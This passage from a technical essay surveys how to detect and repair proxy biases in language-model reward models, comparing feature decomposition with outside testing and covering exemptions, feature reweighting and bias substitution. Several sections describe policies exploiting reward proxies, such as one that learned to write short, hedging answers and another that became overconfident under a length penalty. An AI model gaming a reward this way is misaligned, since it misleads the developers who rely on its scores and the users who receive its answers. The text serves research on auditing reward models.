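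An outside search for unnamed biases needs much more text than a single test, but it generates that text itself. Five rounds of the search by Wang and colleagues involve roughly 10,000 attribute-prompt combinations per topic, and their main expense was paying for the judge. Training an SAE takes hours of computation, but an auditor can then reuse it for any number of attributes. Decomposition could therefore require fewer resources than outside testing over many audits of the same reward model, but it doesn't when an auditor is checking only one suspected attribute.

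### Locating the cause

Outside tests can identify which change in the text raises the score, but only an inside test can identify which part of the model responds to that change. This matters most when the developers plan to edit the model, or when one mechanism produces several biases. The SAE feature in the auditing replication fired for many unrelated habits, which an outside search would have listed separately. Editing that feature might have affected all of them, but it might also have affected how the model handles the technical text the feature normally responds to.

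If the developers plan to retrain the reward model on corrected examples, they may not need to know where the proxy is, because an outside search produces pairs that show the fault. The two approaches also work well in sequence. Wang and colleagues suggest low-level oddities such as triple spacing as targets for research on the model's internals. An auditor could add triple-spaced text to the audit distribution and then search for the features that raise its score.

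### A fair comparison

No published study appears to have compared decomposition with outside testing on the same reward models with known proxies. The biases that Wang and colleagues planted wouldn't work for this comparison. They changed the score after the reward model had calculated it, so a decomposition of the model wouldn't find them.

The designers should instead train reward models to reproduce an altered score, made by adding a planted component to the original:

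$$P = s\left(\sqrt{a}\,Z+\sqrt{1-a}\,U\right)$$

$Z$ is the attribute and $U$ is an unrelated property of the text, both scaled to variance 1. The component's association with the attribute is $a$, and the designers choose $s$ to give the influence they want. If the original score is unrelated to both $Z$ and $U$, the squared correlation between the new score and the attribute is simply association times influence. This gives the size of the signal available to an auditor who looks only at scores:

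| Planted proxy | Association | Influence | Correlation between score and attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Low influence | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Low association | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Masked | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

For the masked proxy, the designers add a second component that cancels the correlation on the audit distribution. They also need a held-out set of responses on which the two components don't cancel out, to confirm that the reward model has learned both.

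The way a bias is planted could determine the result. In chat models, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how often outside auditing succeeded. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on narrowly implanted behaviours can vary with the training and may not transfer to natural ones. The designers should therefore use several training methods and plant some attributes that a language model wouldn't guess. They should also include reward models with natural biases that matched pairs have already established, such as the penalty for hedging.

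The auditors shouldn't know which proxies are present. One group would use outside tests alone, and another would add decomposition. *How to train your model organism* recommends this combination because anyone with access to a model's activations can almost certainly query the model too. A third group would get an SAE with random feature directions, to show whether the learned features help. All groups should have the same limits on computation, language-model calls and working time. Because an SAE can be reused, the study should report results both with and without counting the resources used to train it.

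The main results would be recall, reported separately for masked and unmasked proxies, and the number of false alarms. *AuditBench* counted an attempt as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so wrong guesses didn't lower the score. In an audit, though, each false alarm could lead developers to remove something useful. The designers should test every reported proxy with matched pairs on new prompts. If a proxy they didn't plant passes this test, it is a real discovery, since the original reward model will have biases of its own.

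The comparison also needs many reward models, because repeated attempts on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. Sixteen attempts on each of ten models could give little more information than ten independent attempts.

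## Judging a proxy, removing it and checking again

Whichever method finds a proxy, the developers still have to decide whether it is a fault. A component can pass every test for association and influence and still do what the developers want. For example, extra detail can make an answer better, and a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is correct.

### The judgement oracle

Datta and colleagues separate detection from judgement. The search returns a witness, the part of the program that passes both thresholds. A "normative judgment oracle" then decides whether that proxy use is appropriate, and the program breaks the rule only if the oracle rejects a witness. The oracle stands for a person or a committee, and the mathematics doesn't determine how they should decide. But the witness gives them a specific part of the program to examine, which a correlation between score and attribute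 would not.

Datta and colleagues acted as the oracle themselves in their experiments. One model predicted whether a secondary school student's grades would suffer, with alcohol use as the protected attribute. The search flagged a condition on low study time, which predicts drinking. They accepted it because study time is clearly relevant to grades. Other models chose whom to target with credit advertisements, with health as the protected attribute. There, they accepted a condition on income but thought one on the number of children might be inappropriate.

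Those judgments are easier than the ones a reward model needs, because people disagree about what makes an answer good. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses using a shared rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks. Developers should therefore record who judged a proxy and their reasons.

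The same paper defines an attribute as spurious if the true quality of a response doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed attributes are fixed. The judge can apply this definition to length by asking whether the longer of two equally correct and equally detailed answers deserves a higher score.

### Exempt variables

Yeom and colleagues build part of the judgement into the search. The auditor names one input, $X_1$, as exempt because its use is justified. Let $P \setminus X_1$ be a component without the contribution of $X_1$. A proxy $P$ is exempt if $P \setminus X_1$ is not a proxy and

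$$\mathrm{Asc}(P,Z) < \mathrm{Asc}(X_1,Z) + \epsilon'$$

where $\epsilon'$ is a small tolerance. The inequality stops other inputs from hiding behind the exempt one. Suppose $X_2$ is unrelated to $Z$, but $X_1 + X_2$ equals $Z$ exactly. Without $X_1$ the component is harmless, yet adding $X_2$ has turned a partial predictor of the attribute into a perfect one.

The search now needs two versions. The first fixes $\alpha_1 = 0$, so it can only return components that leave out the exempt input. The second keeps the exempt input but raises the association threshold to $\max(\epsilon,\ \mathrm{Asc}(X_1,Z)+\epsilon')$. If either version finds a proxy, the model has one that the exemption doesn't cover. The approximate problem stays convex in both, so it is still fast to solve.

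Yeom and colleagues tried this on the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, which scores people's risk of being involved in a shooting as a victim or perpetrator. They had no access to the model, so they trained a linear regression on its eight inputs, using data from 290,085 people. The regression explained about 80% of the variance in the scores. Its proxies for race were weak. The strongest had an influence of 0.11 at an association threshold of 0.03, and only 0.003 at a threshold of 0.06.

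Gang membership was the input most associated with race. When it was exempted, every component that still counted against the model had an association with race below 0.033, so much of the proxy use came from that one input. Yeom and colleagues justify the exemption by the link between gangs and violence, but if the police recorded gang membership less accurately for one race than for another, the exemption would cover that error too.

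Exempting a single variable made little difference in the Communities and Crimes data, where many overlapping columns form proxies of similar strength. Yeom and colleagues leave exempting several variables to future work. SAE features overlap in much the same way, so an audit of a reward model would probably need a method that allows several exemptions.

### Length, with correctness exempt

Suppose longer answers are right more often, so a reward model's correctness feature has an association of 0.32 with length. The auditor exempts it and sets $\epsilon = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\epsilon' = 0.05$. The rest of the reward is one feature for list formatting. Here are two versions of that reward, with correctness contributing $0.8Z$ plus noise of variance 1.36 in both:

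| List feature's contribution | Its association with length | Association of the whole reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2Z + noise (variance 0.46) | 0.08 | 0.35 | Exempt |
| 0.5Z + noise (variance 0.75) | 0.25 | 0.44 | Not exempt |

Without the exemption, both rewards would count as proxies for length. With the exemption, the first reward does not, because its list feature adds little information about length beyond what correctness already provides. The second still does, because it exceeds the raised threshold of 0.37. Its list feature alone is below both thresholds, so only the inequality identifies this reward as a proxy.

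Exempting a feature is risky because the exemption covers everything the feature responds to. A feature labeled "correctness" may also respond to length or a firm tone. Where answers can be checked, the auditor can avoid relying on the label by setting $Z$ to only the part of length that actual correctness doesn't explain. Any remaining association can't come from right answers being longer.

For confidence, it's better to narrow the attribute and run the search only on wrong answers, where a hedged version should outscore a direct one. Exempting confidence altogether would cover confident mistakes as well as confident right answers. A component that rewards a direct tone on wrong answers is a fault, even if it is useful on right answers. Deleting it everywhere would remove something the developers want, so they need a repair that depends on whether the answer is likely to be right.

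### Replacing a component with a constant

Datta and colleagues repair a program by simplifying it. For each flagged step that the oracle rejects, their algorithm tries replacing the step, or a smaller step inside it, with the constant that preserves the most accuracy. Among the replacements that bring association or influence down to the threshold, it picks the one that loses the least accuracy. Then it searches the whole program again, and repeats the process until no violations are left. The process has to end because every replacement makes the program smaller.

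To measure how much the repair changed a model's predictions, researchers trained one decision tree to predict students' grades and another to predict drinking, then planted the second inside the first at random positions. After the repair, the share of predictions that matched the unrepaired model's fell in proportion to the planted proxy's influence.

In a reward model, a constant makes no difference between responses to the same prompt, so this repair amounts to subtracting the component. If the component is uncorrelated with the rest of the reward, has influence $I$, and everything is normally distributed, the share of response pairs that change order is

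$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{1-I}$$

That gives 7% for an influence of 0.05, 15% for 0.2 and 25% for 0.5, so removing even a weak proxy changes a fair number of comparisons. Some of these changes will be improvements, because the proxy had made the worse response score higher, but counting them requires labelled pairs.

Repeating the search matters as much as the subtraction. In the earlier example with cancelling features, subtracting $c_1 + c_2$ alone would change the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to −0.46. The next search would then find $c_3$, the penalty that the two features had been offsetting.

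### Lowering a weight in the reward head

Subtracting a component is all or nothing, but a developer may only want to weaken it. In SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built on sparse features, this takes one edit. Multiplying a feature's weight $w_i$ by $k$ changes the score by

$$(k-1)\,z_i\,w_i$$

which is zero wherever the feature's activation $z_i$ is zero. A $k$ of 0 deletes the feature and 0.5 halves its effect.

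In the earlier safety experiment, Zhang and colleagues raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts by changing one such weight. The scores of other responses, including bad answers to safety prompts, barely moved, so the edit apparently did more than reward the topic of safety.

The experiment strengthened a preference that developers want. Weakening a proxy uses the same arithmetic, but it may work less well. A safety feature is inactive on most prompts, whereas a length feature would be active on nearly all of them, so changing its weight would shift nearly every score. Zhang and colleagues measured only scores, so we can't infer from their result how a policy would behave under the edited reward.

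The edit takes almost no computation and is easy to undo. Its side effects depend on what else the feature responds to. It also requires a reward head that takes sparse features as input. An ordinary head takes activations as input, so changing it along one feature's direction also changes the contribution of every feature that overlaps with that direction. The projections by Fein and colleagues have this effect.

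### Training on separate reward terms

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and train the policy on several separately measured terms. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy. For each of 800 questions, a language model wrote two sets of evidence supporting opposite positions. The policy's answer to each set, without pressure from a user, was the baseline. Other prompts added a user who asserted one of the positions and whose authority ranged from a student's to a Nobel laureate's.

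A small classifier estimates the probability that one text entails another ($p_e$) or contradicts it ($p_c$). With $b$ for the baseline that matches the evidence, $y$ for the response and $o$ for the user's opinion, the terms are:

| Term | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | $1 - p_c(b,y)$ | Always |
| Context fidelity | $p_e(b,y)$ | Always |
| Position consistency | $p_e(b,y) - p_c(b,y)$ | When the evidence opposes the user |
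| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | 1 if the response hedges, plus $p_e(o,y)$ | Always |
| Factual correctness | $p_e(b,y)$ | Maths and physics |

The reward is a weighted sum of these, with weights that the researchers chose by experiment.

Mohsin and colleagues removed one term at a time. Four of the removals each mainly hurt a different metric, while removing factual correctness mainly hurt the same metric as removing context fidelity. They take these results as evidence that the terms govern independent behaviours, but the formulas don't fully support this, because the five terms contain only three distinct quantities. Factual correctness is identical to context fidelity, and position consistency equals pressure resistance plus context fidelity minus 1. Removing one of these redundant terms only changes the weights on the others.

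The training reduced sycophancy, even under a form of pressure absent from the training data. On SycophancyEval questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is stronger evidence than the study's own metrics, one of which is hard to interpret. The main results treat a higher "context faithfulness" score as better, but in a check with artificial responses, perfectly resistant ones scored 0.001 and fully sycophantic ones scored 0.75.

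The method requires paired evidence for every question, a classifier to score the terms, weights to tune and two stages of training. For Llama 3.1, the first stage, ordinary fine-tuning on the baselines, increased the drift in factual answers under pressure from 0.030 to 0.143, and the second stage brought it back to 0.031. The method didn't reduce sycophancy in cases where the policy needed to challenge a question's framing or the user's moral view.

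The reward was aimed at agreement, but it also changed the length of answers. In an early run, the policy learned to write short, hedging answers that averaged fewer than 60 tokens, until Mohsin and colleagues gave zero reward to anything under 60 words. The reward may have changed confidence as well, because the agreement penalty lowers the reward for hedging even when the doubt is justified. None of the study's five metrics measures whether confidence matches accuracy.

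### When removing one bias moves another

In a small example from 2017, Datta and colleagues showed that a retrained model can form a new proxy after the old one is removed. They trained a decision tree on US census data to predict high incomes, with marital status as the protected attribute. The tree used a column for relationship status, an obvious proxy. They deleted the column and retrained, and the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy. Its association with marital status and its influence on the tree's predictions were each about 0.1.

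*Reward Bias Substitution* studies the same problem in reward models, where the new bias can concern a different attribute from the old one. It starts from a measure of how much the reward $r$ relies on each of several attributes, collected in a list $\Phi$:

$$g = \left(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

The averages are over the audit distribution, and $g$, called the linear reliance, holds the weights of the linear combination of attributes that best predicts the reward. A typical repair for attribute $i$ subtracts $g_i \phi_i$ from the reward. On the audit distribution, this makes reliance on that attribute exactly zero and leaves reliance on the others unchanged, so the repaired model passes an audit for attribute $i$ by construction.

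A policy trained on the repaired reward may still change in other ways. Take a reward that adds up length, confidence and quality with a weight of 1 each, and scale all three to variance 1. In the starting policy's responses, longer answers are less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and somewhat better (0.3), while confidence and quality are unrelated. If the attributes are normally distributed, optimisation of strength $\beta$ moves their averages by $\beta$ times their covariance matrix times the weights. At $\beta = 1$:

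| Attribute | Weight before and after the repair | Policy's average before and after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 → 0 | 0.8 → −0.2 |
| Confidence | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Quality | 1 → 1 | 1.3 → 1.0 |

The policy becomes twice as confident even though the weight on confidence stays the same. While the reward favoured long answers, it indirectly favoured hedged ones, which held confidence down. Quality falls because length had been a sign of quality.

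The paper classifies repairs by whether the true quality of the policy's responses changed and whether any unwanted attribute other than the repair's target changed.

| True quality | No other unwanted attribute moves | Another unwanted attribute moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect on the policy | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

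A change in either direction counts, so a repair that also reduced sycophancy would go in the right-hand column. Auditors should report the direction as well as the label.

Overcorrection happens either because the repair subtracted too much or because the attribute carried real information about quality. To find out which, a developer can try subtracting a quarter, half and three-quarters of the original amount. If one of these gives better responses than the unrepaired reward, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the attribute was probably informative.

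### What scores on the audit distribution can't show

The paper proves that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited response.

The proof holds the audit data, the reward and the repair fixed and changes only the starting policy. In the example above, removing the length bonus changes average confidence by $-\beta\rho$ and average quality by $-\beta\kappa$, where $\rho$ and $\kappa$ are length's correlations with confidence and quality in the starting policy's responses. Four starting policies then give four outcomes at $\beta = 1$:

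| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

A benchmark such as RewardBench 2 uses a fixed set of responses, so it returns the same scores in all four cases.

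The theorem depends on the audited responses coming from somewhere other than the starting policy, so an auditor who samples from that policy can measure the correlations and forecast the drift before training. By the rule that Shapira and colleagues proved for weak optimisation, subtracting a component $P$ changes the average of an attribute $A$ by about $-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,P)$, with the covariance taken within prompts. Estimating this covariance takes only one pass over the responses for each suspect attribute. Under strong optimisation the forecast may fail, so the auditor has to check the trained policy's responses.

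Scores that depend only on rankings also cannot detect changes in the reward's scale. Doubling every reward changes no ranking, but it makes optimisation stronger. Repairs also change the reward's spread, sometimes increasing it. For example, if three attributes have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, and the first has correlations of −0.6 and −0.4 with the other two, removing the first raises the reward's variance from 1.25 to 2.00 and its standard deviation by 26%. Developers should therefore rescale the repaired reward before comparing policies, or they may mistake stronger optimisation for an effect of the repair.

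The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. In a simulation with a curved reward, shifting only the average length of the audited responses changed the estimated reliance on length from 1.0 to −1.4, because the slope of a curve depends on where it is measured. One version of the repair then caused harmful substitution. The other improved quality but also moved the second unwanted attribute, which stood in for confidence.

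### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To see whether substitution happens in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leaderboard-topping reward model from the earlier bias tests. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the score:

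$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

They ran 600 training steps with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 and 8, four times each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

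Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained policy, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

The length penalty probably raised confidence by discouraging hedges, which add words. The reward model also already scores answers higher without them. However, the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could lower accuracy directly.

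The penalty was also a fixed amount, chosen without estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model already gives lower scores to long maths solutions. A penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens may have done much more than remove a bias, so a gentler correction might do less harm. Still, this is the clearest demonstration so far that correcting for length can damage something else while the length figures look fine.

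A preference for brevity could also favour agreement, although the training run showed no such effect. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt.

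### Published repairs under the same test

The researchers also re-tested two published repairs for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One repair fits a smooth curve to score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 with prompts pooled. The pooled figure did not show the repair's other effects. Within prompts, all four newer reward models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the repair. On maths problems, the correlations were positive for all five models, and one model's choices became 3.6 points less accurate.

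The other repair was the projection by Fein and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Reward Bias Substitution*. It worked better, improving the selected responses for four of the five reward models.

A survey of 30 published works on reducing bias found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, the quality of the policy's responses fell in at least one setting, counting the two re-tests. Another 12 reported that quality improved but didn't track a stated list of other biases, so their results are consistent with either real or contaminated success. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's responses, even though many targeted length.

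Many of the repairs may work, but a developer choosing among them can't tell from the published results which ones do.

### Checking the repair on the policy's own responses

The paper also proves that the outcomes can be told apart if the auditor compares the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the repaired one, and tracks every attribute on the list. This follows almost directly from how it defines the outcomes, but it does settle what to measure. For a repair based on features, the check would go like this:

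1. Forecast how the repair will move each suspect attribute, using responses from the starting policy.
2. Produce two sets of responses to the same new prompts, one selected or trained with the original reward and one with the repaired reward, after giving both rewards the same spread.
3. Compare the two sets on accuracy and on the averages of all the suspect attributes, including any that the repair didn't target.
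4. Run the component search again on the new responses, once for each suspect attribute, and recompute every component's association and influence.

The fourth step can't replace the third. In the example with normally distributed attributes, optimisation shifts the averages but leaves the covariances unchanged. Association and influence depend only on variances and covariances, so they would stay the same even though confidence had doubled. The fourth step matters when the policy's responses vary in new ways, for example when a feature that used to cancel a length bonus is no longer active. The auditor should recompute the SAE's leftover at the same time, because the SAE may reconstruct the new text less well.

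Searching for all the suspected proxies together also protects against repairs that undo earlier ones. For example, a developer might remove a length bonus, find that answers are overconfident, and then reward hedging, which may make answers long again because hedges add words. The developer could get some warning of this from the covariances between the removed components and the other attributes.

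Producing the new responses with best-of-N selection takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it can only choose among responses the starting policy already generates. Reinforcement learning can reach text that the starting policy would almost never generate, so a short training run is the stronger test. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same repair can succeed with one and fail with another.

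Some differences between the two sets will be noise. The paper suggests treating a change as real only if it exceeds its margin of error, though checking many attributes will still raise some false alarms. A clean result covers only the attributes on the list. To find other biases, developers can have a language model propose them from the new high-scoring responses, then test its suggestions with matched pairs. Any new component that the search flags goes back to the judge, who decides whether it is another fault or a sign that the policy has learned to give better answers.
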